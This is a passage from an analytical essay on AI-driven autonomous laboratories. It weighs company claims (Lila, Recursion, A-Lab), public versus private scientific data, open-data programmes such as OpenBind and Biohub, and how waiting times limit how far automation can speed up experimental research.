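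To judge how impressive this is, an outsider would need to know how many "stupid" suggestions failed. Nangia says Lila's chief executive claims that two scientists used the platform to find electrodes that perform comparably to platinum and cost a thousandth as much. But nickel costs less than a thousandth as much as platinum per kilogram, so almost any catalyst made from common metals would have a similar price advantage. Matching platinum's performance for thousands of hours is the difficult part, and the account doesn't mention durability.

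Lila's chief executive said that three people with no expertise in messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, took four months to find sequences more than three times as efficient as those in the main Covid vaccines. Efficiency means how much protein cells make from the mRNA. More protein might allow a smaller dose, but it doesn't by itself make a better vaccine.

The other prominent example is a CAR-T therapy, which equips a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Doctors usually remove the cells, engineer them and put them back. Lila is developing a version that engineers them inside the body, and it had results in non-human primates within six months. The company puts the cost at about 1% of the leading competitor's programme. Scientific American points out that this is a company case study rather than an independent benchmark. A later entrant can also save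 a lot of money, with or without AI, by copying what the leader has already shown to work.

As of December 2025, according to Nangia, Lila had released no data on its four headline discoveries: the mRNA constructs, the catalysts, a large set of antibodies and other binding molecules, and a material that captures carbon dioxide. Beam promised more details the following month. For the catalysts, a useful paper would give their composition, how much current they produced at a given voltage and how long they lasted, so that another laboratory could make them. To show that the private corpus mattered, Lila would also need a record of what a general model suggested when given the same results in context.

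Beam told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". Lila prefers fast rounds of careful experiments to the enormous, noisy screens common in biology. Its approach therefore relies more on the feedback claim than its advertised token count suggests, although Beam would presumably reply that the tokens are what make the model intelligent.

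### Volume and the other ingredients

Comparing the four programmes can show whether those with more data were more successful, but it can't isolate the effect of any one factor because the programmes differ in almost every way.

| | AlphaFold | Recursion | A-Lab in 2023 | Lila |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | About 170,000 structures, plus related sequences | More than 50 petabytes | About 350 recipes | More than 10 trillion tokens |
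| Target | Positions of atoms in a protein | Drugs that help patients | Chosen crystals | Many, across several sciences |
| Common format | Yes, worldwide | Within the company | Within the laboratory | Unknown |
| Quality of measurement | Good, with much of the underlying data open to checks | Consistent images, but only indirectly related to disease | Automatic identification that needed correction | Hard to judge from outside |
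| Outside test | Blind contest | Clinical trials | Re-analysis by critics and reviewers | Little published data |

The structure files that AlphaFold 2 uses take up roughly 200 gigabytes, and the sequence databases bring the total to less than 3 terabytes. Recursion has more than 15,000 times as much data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a finished structure summarizes much bulkier measurements, while Recursion keeps the photographs. But that difference is also part of why AlphaFold succeeded with less data, since structural biologists had already turned their measurements into the exact quantity it had to predict.

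Recursion needs to know whether a person will get better, but its images show how a cell looks after a few days in a plastic well. The images are consistent, and clinical trials are as strict an outside test as any in science. Still, another billion images would describe the cells more precisely without showing whether a patient would get better. Data from patients might help more, and Recursion has paid to use another company's cancer records.

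A-Lab had a clear target and a direct measurement, but its software did not interpret the measurement reliably enough to support its team's claims. The remedy was to carefully recheck 40 samples, and collecting thousands more with the same software would not have helped.

AlphaFold succeeded on a problem that had a single correct answer and a public contest. Most important problems in science don't, so the founders could object that AlphaFold is the wrong standard, and that a company that waited for such conditions might never start. Lila, with its broad scope, is betting that a model can learn to work without them. That may turn out to be right, but AlphaFold can't be used as an example of what Lila's approach will achieve, because it had those advantages.

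## Whether the data must be private

Publishing a dataset doesn't change the data, so a model trained on it is equally good whether or not a rival has a copy. Exclusive ownership can therefore help in only two ways. It can keep the holder ahead of its rivals, which is a commercial advantage and needn't lead to any extra discoveries. It can also give someone a reason to pay for data that nobody would otherwise collect, which could lead to many.

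### What a company gains from secrecy

A dataset might cost $100 million to collect and be worth $150 million to a company that keeps it secret, but only $60 million to that company if five rivals have it too. If each rival would gain $40 million from it, sharing produces $260 million of value in total, compared with $150 million under secrecy. But a company that had to share would lose $40 million, so it wouldn't collect the data. Secrecy is therefore better than having no dataset, but it would be better still for a public funder to pay the $100 million and give the data away.

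Companies that build autonomous laboratories need a return on their investment. Techpolitik's newsletter article *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* points out that Periodic and Lila are building laboratories to make their own discoveries, not to sell experiments to others. Their income will have to come from materials or drugs they license or sell.

Competitors can't copy data they can't see, as Maini argued, but they can often make the same measurements themselves. If better robots cut the cost of an experiment by 30% a year, the $100 million dataset would cost about $34 million to repeat three years later. A rival could also skip much of the work, because once a company sells a new alloy, anyone can buy a piece and find out what it is made of. The product doesn't reveal which experiments failed, so those results may stay exclusive longest.

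A single owner can also make every instrument record its settings in the same way. Techpolitik explains why a whole field struggles to do this. Everyone would benefit from compatible equipment, but instrument makers profit from locking customers in, and few laboratories can afford to fix the problem for others. A company that owns all its equipment avoids the problem, "but only for one organisation". Journals and funders can also enforce a standard, as the Protein Data Bank shows.

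### What secrecy costs everyone else

Any number of people can use a dataset without using it up. If five companies each secretly test 300 materials chosen at random from the same 1,000 candidates, they will test about 832 different candidates between them. The other 668 of their 1,500 tests will repeat a competitor's. If they shared results, they could cover every candidate with 1,000 tests. The waste would be greater if the companies all used similar general models to choose what to test first.

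Some repetition is useful because a second laboratory may catch the first one's mistake. But somebody has to compare the two results, and companies that keep their results secret never find out that their results conflict.

Outsiders can't check private results either. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that producing a candidate discovery is now easier than verifying it. It cites Lila and Periodic as well-funded companies that had released little peer-reviewed validation by July 2026. Periodic announced Neon two months later, but chose the test problems itself. The roadmap says companies should meet the same verification standards as public laboratories and keep the same records of how they obtained each result.

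Keeping data private also does not reduce publication bias. A company that logs every failed reaction corrects the bias for its own model, but general models and other chemists still learn mostly from successes.

### Is the divide widening?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, reviews AI in biology by interviewing experts. The spring 2026 edition of its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* predicts that gaps in the available data will widen the divide between open and proprietary models, and warns that advanced capabilities could become concentrated in rich companies.

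Its main example is Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Isomorphic has reported large gains from a new design system. NTI attributes these gains to both private data and unpublished methods, so it is unclear how much the data contributed. NTI also mentions Boltz, which has a widely used open model and has agreed to train models on Pfizer's private data. Here Pfizer had the data but went to an outside developer for the modelling. The group behind OpenFold released all its training data, but NTI regards this as an exception.

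NTI also expects that, in two to five years, automated cycles of design, testing and retraining could produce gains that compound quickly and are hard to reverse. If so, whoever starts first could stay ahead, which would be consistent with the ownership claim. MELLODDY's diminishing returns are a reason to doubt this, although its companies trained on existing results and did not use a model to choose new experiments.

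One argument for restricting access, apart from profit, is safety. NTI accepts that keeping powerful biological tools private may prevent some misuse, but adds that doing so also makes it harder for governments to know what the tools can do.

Google DeepMind favors open data. In July 2026 it argued that AI agents give funders a strong reason to create new open datasets, and that agents might eventually help decide which ones to fund. It also wants governments to consider central automated laboratories where scientists apply for time, as they already do at American national laboratories. The economic case for open data is good, since an agent can quickly reuse a public dataset for questions its collectors never considered. But a company that builds strong models also gains when other people's data is free. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, publicly supported a new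 open dataset on drugs and proteins in 2025, while Isomorphic kept its own design system private.

### OpenBind

The dataset Hassabis supported is OpenBind, a British project to measure how small molecules attach to proteins. Such measurements could help models predict which molecules might work as drugs. The government's announcement, *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* (2025), promised up to £8 million and set a five-year target of more than 500,000 structures, with measurements of how tightly the molecules bind. That would be 20 times the public data from the previous half-century.

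OpenBind works at Diamond Light Source, a machine in Oxfordshire that produces extremely bright X-rays. Its first release, in May 2026, contained 800 measurements made in seven months, according to Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026). *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) gives a more detailed count: 925 cases of a molecule binding to a protein, involving 699 compounds. In August the project released another 717 structures.

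That makes roughly 1,640 structures, about a third of one per cent of the target. Reaching 500,000 in five years would take more than 8,000 a month, over 70 times the rate in the first seven months. The funding is also far too small for the target, since £8 million would provide only £16 per structure. The government always intended to find other investors, and Diamond Light Source describes the work so far as a foundation phase. OpenBind has shown that it can produce and publish data quickly by past standards, but not yet that it can do so at anything near the promised scale.

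The August release included a model, OpenBind-0, trained on the Protein Data Bank. Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that at least one of its best 25 predictions was right 92.2% of the time for an enzyme from the virus EV-A71, but less than 8% of the time for an enzyme that the dengue and Zika viruses use to copy themselves. The models often put the molecule in the wrong pocket of that second enzyme, which is flexible and unlike most of the proteins they had trained on. New measurements could fill this kind of gap. However, further training on structures of the same target helped in only some cases, so more data may not be enough.

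### Three larger programmes

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to double the productivity and influence of American research in ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2025), which leads it. The order gave the department 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from government, universities and companies, 240 days to review its robotic laboratories, and 270 days to demonstrate a working platform (American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*).

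The U.S. Department of Energy reported that partners had committed more than $800 million by late 2026. It had also chosen the first Genesis Mission projects, nearly 300 in all, listed in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). A shared platform, the American Science Cloud, now connects models, datasets and computers across the national laboratories. Its first funding round gives access to 342 organisations, including companies, according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*.

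Public funding doesn't guarantee public data, though. NTI notes that the order requires "uniform and stringent data access and management processes" for collaborators outside the federal government, and concludes that even government-sponsored work may not be open. Genesis could end up sharing its data with a very large but restricted group, whereas the Protein Data Bank is open to anyone. Its success will also be hard to judge unless the department sets clearer targets. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urges the department to choose challenges with measurable outcomes.

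The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is building a network of automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. NSF first planned to spend up to $100 million on at most six sites. In July 2026 it awarded $380 million to 20 teams over four years, and the Astera Institute, a philanthropy, added more than $20 million to encourage open data and rapid publication (NSF). The NSF (2025) call for proposals required the sites to develop common standards for data and the descriptions that accompany it. This helps with the problem Techpolitik describes, but common standards only make data easier to combine. Companies will also be able to use the laboratories, so the amount of open data will depend on what users have to publish.

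Biohub, a non-profit research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has made the clearest promise of open data. Its Virtual Biology Initiative, launched in April 2026, will spend $500 million over five years on the data and instruments needed for predictive models of human cells, and Biohub (2026) says it will make the data it generates free to everyone. Outside research will receive $100 million, and $400 million will fund Biohub's own work, which includes new microscopes as well as measurements. The initiative builds on the Billion Cells Project, which coordinates 17 projects at universities and institutes. Biohub says predictive models will need orders of magnitude more data than exists today, and it is asking other funders to help.

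Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say public programmes can't match the pace at which companies are building robotic laboratories. Total funding doesn't fully explain this, since the NSF network and Biohub's initiative have about $900 million between them, while Lila had raised $550 million by the end of 2025 and Periodic raised $300 million in its founding round. But NSF's money is spread over 20 teams, averaging less than $5 million a year each, whereas Periodic can put all of its money into a few kinds of material.

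### Between secret and open

Companies can train a model together without showing one another their data, as the drug companies in MELLODDY did. Members then lose less to secrecy, but outsiders still can't use the data or check it for errors. The companies whose data would help most also have the least reason to join. A company with 900,000 relevant measurements gains little from partners who have 100,000 between them, though its data would help them a great deal.

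A consortium can instead share the parts that no member expects to profit from alone. Companies helped build OpenFold3 partly to avoid each developing the same basic model, according to Business Wire. Members can then train the shared model further on their own data.

Delayed release may be a better compromise. A company could use its results privately for two or three years to get ahead, then publish them. A company whose data is growing fast would give up very little. If Periodic's training corpus really did double every month for a year, the data it started with would be only about 0.02% of the final total. The old results might still include some of the most valuable ones, so a company could ask to keep those private for longer.

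Publishing only failures can reveal a company's successes. If a company is known to have tested 100 combinations of temperature and time, and publishes 95 failures, its rivals will look closely at the other five. A list of failures without the matching successes would also give a model a distorted picture, as the literature does now. A company could avoid both problems by releasing the complete records of projects it has abandoned. Its main reason to keep them private would be that it benefits if competitors waste money on the same dead ends, although everyone else is worse off.

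### How to test for an advantage from exclusivity

A company with private data may beat its rivals because of the data or because of better methods. Methods alone can make a large difference. On the enzyme FatA, Colbert reports a success rate of 28.2% for OpenBind-0 and 39.4% for Protenix, another open model. Both learned from the public archive of structures, so Protenix did not need private measurements to get its 11-point lead. A technique that steers OpenBind-0 away from physically impossible shapes also raised its success rate on a broader test from 48% to 61% without any new data.

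If data explains the advantage, researchers still have to show that the advantage depends on nobody else having the data. OpenBind could test this in the blind challenges it plans to hold. Before publishing a new batch of structures, it could give the batch to a random half of the entrants and have everyone predict results that nobody has seen. It would then publish the batch and hold a second round with new questions.

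If the first group lost its lead in the second round, that would be good evidence that exclusive access gives an advantage, but only while it lasts. If the group kept its lead after everyone had the data, it would have learned something from its early start that the others did not get from publication. If it led in neither round, the data was not decisive for those questions.

Predicting how a molecule binds falls short of discovering a drug. A stronger test would give both groups the same budget to make and test new molecules, and count how many worked. Another team could try to repeat the most useful measurements for a tenth of their original cost. If that team caught up, it would weaken the claim that the data must be private, even where the data itself was essential, because rivals could pay to produce similar data.

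## How fast experimental science can be automated

The training claim and the feedback claim lead to different timetables. If models must train on large volumes of new data before they can make discoveries, laboratories will first have to spend months or years gathering it. If models only need experiments to test their ideas, discovery can start now, but checking each idea will take as long as cells take to grow or powders to react.

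Money also speeds up experiments more when they don't depend on one another. Suppose a training set needs a million measurements, most of them independent, and one robotic line can make 1,000 a day. One line would take almost three years, but ten would take about 100 days. Adding lines doesn't save time in this way when each test depends on the result of the last.

### A 100-day research cycle

Imagine that one round of research takes 100 days. Scientists spend 40 of them thinking, 30 handling samples and 30 waiting for cells to grow or reactions to finish. Now suppose AI reduces the thinking to almost nothing and robots handle the samples ten times as fast. The round still takes 3 + 30 = 33 days, so research goes about three times as fast. In general,

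gain = 1 / (0.4/a + 0.3/b + 0.3/c)

where a, b and c are the speed-ups in thinking, handling and waiting. If c stays at 1, the gain can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however large a and b become. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

If each round depends on the last, ten rounds take 330 days. A laboratory with a hundred times as many robots could run a hundred such projects at once, but none of them would finish sooner.

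The result depends heavily on how the 100 days divide up. The table applies the same improvements to three hypothetical cycles.

| Thinking | Handling | Waiting | Days left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 3.0 times |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9.1 times |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 63 | 1.6 times |

If Beam is right that intelligence, not throughput, limits the greatest discoveries, they belong in the second row. A laboratory manager who commented on the essay *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* offers some anecdotal support. The manager's rule of thumb is that success at the bench is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. After two weeks of giving an AI agent much of the preparation and record-keeping, the manager reported getting two to three times as much done, without new robots. But the rule describes a scientist's effort, not how long an experiment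 takes. It leaves out time spent waiting for cells to grow, because the scientist can do other work then.

Better predictions can also save time by reducing the number of rounds. If a protein needs seven mutations and researchers find them one at a time, the work takes 231 days at 33 days a round. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* describes a method that trains a model on about 200 carefully chosen variants and then predicts which combinations will work best. It produced highly active versions of three proteins, with up to seven mutations each, and the researchers tested as few as nine of the model's proposals. One round to measure the training variants and another to test the proposals would take 66 days. Training on experimental data can save a lot of time, but in this case a few hundred relevant measurements were enough.

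A large training set might save rounds on many projects. Suppose a company spends two years collecting one, and its model then needs four rounds per project where a general model needs ten. The company finishes its first project on day 862, while a rival that started immediately with the general model finishes on day 330. If both do one project after another, the company pulls ahead on the fourth. If the general model needed only seven rounds, the company would pull ahead on the eighth. The strictest version of the training claim implies that the rival would discover nothing even after completing all its rounds.

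### Materials, cells and patients

The protein-design company Escalante Bio borrows a programming term, "runtime," for the time an experiment takes. Beam told Latent Space that some of Lila's experiments take days or weeks. Lila prefers fast rounds of experiments, but he says the company may start with a big, slow dataset when the model knows nothing about a subject.

Experiments on materials have the fastest rounds. Visitors to Lila can choose a colour, and a machine tries to make quantum dots that emit it. These are tiny crystals whose size determines their colour. The machine completes at least one round of synthesis and measurement during a tour of an hour to an hour and a half. Other recipes are slower. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a robotic experiment on cadmium sulphide quantum dots in which 96 samples spent eight hours at 60 °C. More robots could prepare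 more samples, but the samples would still need eight hours at that temperature.

A better instrument sometimes shortens the wait. Lila tests porous materials that absorb gases such as carbon dioxide. Chemists usually put a known amount of gas into a small chamber with the material, wait, read the pressure, add more gas and repeat. One sample takes about a day, and testing several at once requires extra gas lines. Lila now measures a different property that indicates how much gas was absorbed, and can test 96 samples in about an hour. Latent Space reports an improvement of roughly 2,500 times. Most of that comes from testing samples together, since the wait for a result fell only about 24-fold.

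That is still a very large gain. If all 30 days of waiting in the earlier example shrank by the same factor, the round would take just over four days. But a substitute measurement is useful only while it agrees with the original, and the materials researchers most want to find may be unlike the ones they used to check that agreement.

Robots can speed up the manual work in a cell experiment, but they can't shorten the time the cells need. In a drug screen described in *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, researchers test 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations each, which takes 80,000 wells. Adding the compounds by hand at 15 seconds a well would take 333 hours, more than eight working weeks, so a robot saves a lot of time. The cells still need 48 hours with the compounds and another four with a chemical that shows which have survived. Google DeepMind, which is investing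 in automated laboratories, says they suit only some fields and can't make cells grow or reactions finish any sooner.

Clinical trials are slower still. Even the misleading early signals from Recursion's REC-994 took a year of treatment to appear. The table shows how many rounds, each depending on the one before, would fit into a year if the shortest stated wait were the only thing that took time.

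| Experiment | Shortest round | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lila's quantum dots | About 1.5 hours | About 5,800 |
| Cadmium sulphide quantum dots | 8 hours | About 1,100 |
| Drug screen on cells | 52 hours | About 170 |
| Trial of REC-994 | 1 year | 1 |

Faster laboratory work has a limited effect on how soon patients get a new drug. LabCritics' *CRADLE-1 Seeks to Rewrite the Economics of Protein Engineering* says that refining a promising molecule typically takes 12 to 36 months and costs $5 million to $15 million. The software company Cradle reports doing this four to seven times as fast, which would save 18 to 21 months on a two-year job. If all the other steps to approval took eight years, the total would fall from ten years to about eight and a half.

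Choosing better drugs could matter more than finding them faster. Beam estimated that 5–8% of drugs entering trials are eventually approved, so doubling that share would halve the number of trials behind each new medicine. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and patients' outcomes by 0.1 can be worth more than screening ten or a hundred times as many compounds. Their result suggests that the relevance of experimental data can matter more than its quantity.

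New materials don't need clinical trials, but manufacturers have to qualify them for use, which Latent Space's hosts said can also take about ten years. Manufacturers spend some of that time learning to make the material in quantity. Lila has used one quantum dot recipe at volumes from a few millilitres to almost a litre, which is encouraging but still far below factory volumes.

### Throughput and repairs

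A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, but the comparison is hard to interpret. In 2023 the laboratory tried about 350 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. A person working at a hundredth of that rate would try one every five days. That is plausible for someone who makes one sample at a time, but chemists can put several in the same furnace. A recipe that calls for three hours of baking also takes three hours whether a robot or a person runs it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that reports of throughput state how long each batch took, how many devices ran in parallel, and how much failed attempts and retries added to the work.

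The advantage can be much smaller over a whole project. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Philip Romero's group built an autonomous laboratory to improve proteins. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *‘Self-driving lab’ speeds protein discovery process* reports that its experiment took almost six months, including malfunctions, restocking and a 2.5-month wait for new parts. A team member estimated that a person would need up to a year, so the laboratory was at most about twice as fast. The group thinks the system could complete 20 cycles in about two months with better planning.

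Long automated procedures are fragile because every step has to work. The cadmium sulphide experiment had 19 robotic stages. If each stage succeeded 99% of the time, about 83% of runs would finish without a fault. At 95% per stage, that would fall to 38%.

When something jams at A-Lab at night, a graduate student gets an alert and can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Software can handle some faults alone. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory platform that restarts its equipment after an unexpected fault, because most such faults are temporary, such as a lost connection. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the platform stops until a person checks the equipment and confirms the check on the computer beside the robot. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested a system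 that lets people clear faults by controlling a robot remotely. They present it as an early sign that the idea is feasible.

A fault that stops work from midnight until eight in the morning hardly matters in a 33-day round, but a laboratory running eight-hour rounds loses a full round. As laboratories get faster, they will therefore need more reliable equipment or people on the night shift.

Unnoticed faults are worse. A robot might pick up too little liquid and carry on, and the software would treat the result as a valid measurement. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that such errors build up as the false results influence later experiments. Repeating every sample would catch many of these errors, and extra robots do help here because they can run the repeats at the same time.

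*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) finds that autonomous laboratories fail more often because real materials don't behave as the software assumes than because the software chooses a slightly worse experiment than the best one. For example, mixtures separate, gels set too early and dispensers clog. A smarter model could learn to avoid some of these failures, but it would need data on them, which is another reason to record failed runs.

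Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say that laboratory hardware has advanced more slowly than the software around it. They think fixed equipment suits optimising a known process but holds back open-ended discovery. Beam said connecting a new instrument at Lila now takes roughly 30 days, and he hopes to cut that to 30 minutes within two years. Bai and colleagues use AI agents to write equipment controls, test them in simulation and then refine them on real equipment, under human supervision. They have not yet tested whether reusing these controls reduces the engineering work on later projects.

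### What an automated run costs

Laboratory robots are cheapest per run when they repeat the same procedure many times. *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* estimates that an engineer might need 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to set up a moderately complex procedure. That $4,000 comes to 40 cents a run if the laboratory repeats the procedure 10,000 times, but $80 a run if it needs only 50. The essay describes well-funded biology companies with expensive, little-used liquid-handling machines, and the cost of setting up new procedures helps explain why they are used so little.

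These costs favour collecting a training set over exploring. A company that wants a million similar measurements can spread the set-up cost across all of them, while one that changes its procedure after every result pays it each time. But if AI agents cut the 40 hours to one, the 50 runs would cost only $2 each to set up. Better general models could therefore make the feedback timetable much cheaper, even without shortening the experiments.

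Sharing a laboratory among many customers also spreads the cost, but it has been a difficult business. Transcriptic began offering experiments through a website in 2012, and its successor closed in 2023. A competitor, Emerald Cloud Labs, has survived. Public money now funds shared laboratories too, which may give the approach more time to succeed.

### Research that runs on computers

Most AI research doesn't face these delays because its experiments are computations. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran machine learning experiments for more than 30 days. In its best project, it tried over 200 configurations in several weeks and improved the target score by 52%, with most of the gain in the first 50 experiments. People gave it new directions once every three to five days. A series of 200 laboratory experiments would take 18 years if each took 33 days and depended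 on the result of the one before.

Computer experiments are also easy to check before they start. The agent did a short trial run of each one, which caught faults in 18% of them before a full run wasted computing time. A laboratory can simulate its robots' movements in advance, but growing cells for two minutes won't show whether they will be healthy a week later.

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with the research, though Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports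 that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software.

At that rate, task length would grow about eightfold during one 330-day laboratory project. But the 330 days include no time for thinking, so a model that thinks eight times faster wouldn't finish the project any sooner. It would have to reduce the number of rounds, design quicker measurements or prevent failures, and METR's software tasks don't test whether it can do those things in a laboratory.

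But progress in AI makes a long data-gathering phase riskier. A company that starts collecting data today will have to compete with the general models available when it finishes. Unless its data provides something those models still lack, it may have spent two years matching a cheaper alternative.

### Forecasts

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a biophysicist by training. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes him naming the main obstacles as "data, the speed of the physical world, and intrinsic complexity".

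In the 100-day example, a tenfold gain would require ten-day rounds. If handling still took three days, the waiting would have to fall from 30 days to seven. Alternatively, a laboratory could keep its 33-day rounds and do in three rounds what used to take ten. Amodei's argument relies on improvements of this sort. He points out that much of biology's progress came from a few powerful methods, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, and expects large numbers of capable AI systems to invent more of them. Lila's gas measurement is a modest example of a new method removing a delay that robots couldn't.

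Amodei also argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. This claim has good statistical support. The number of patients a simple trial needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients, so doctors can recruit them sooner. But a trial that tests whether the benefit lasts a year must still run for a year.

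Asimov Press accepts the tenfold goal as a starting point but says that reaching it will require much faster experiments and better data. Its essay covers only work on cells, not animal tests and clinical trials, which are the slowest parts. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* expresses hope for experiments that take days or minutes instead of weeks. The article notes that directed evolution, which has successfully improved proteins through repeated mutation and selection, needs a measurable goal and a manageable set of options. Many biological questions have neither, so fast rounds of experiments alone won't answer them.

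Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the same problem for whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They modelled production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can take over. The effect of automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, the tasks that are essential but hard to improve eventually limit growth, even if machines do everything else extremely well. The formula for the 100-day cycle is a special case with an elasticity of one half.

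So the long-run forecast depends on how far computation can replace experiments. If good simulations remove the need for nine tests in ten, the threefold ceiling no longer applies. Simulations are more likely to achieve this when predicting the stability of a perfect crystal than when predicting a drug's effects in a patient. A very large experimental dataset might eventually make such simulations possible in biology, which would be the best outcome for the training claim, but the cell models built so far are far from good enough.

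In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will keep improving quickly but that its effects will depend more on how fast institutions change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Idle laboratory robots are consistent with their view of institutions, though cheaper set-up might bring many of them into use without deeper reform.

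Sharing results sooner could also remove delays that the 100-day example leaves out. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, points out that laboratories usually learn of one another's results through papers that appear every year or two. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, he imagines 100 AI scientists working on different hypotheses and sharing their raw data every day. One team's failed experiment might then solve another's problem by the next morning. Kelly sells laboratory automation and Sequoia is a venture capital firm, but laboratories without robots could also save months this way. Companies that keep their data private would give up much of this gain.

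People more closely involved in lab work tend to describe smaller gains. Roche said in March that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than with conventional methods, Scientific American reports. Kelly compares his company's automation to Waymo's driverless cars of five years ago. Michael Witherell, who directs the national laboratory that houses A-Lab, says its job is to show that AI can double the pace of science.
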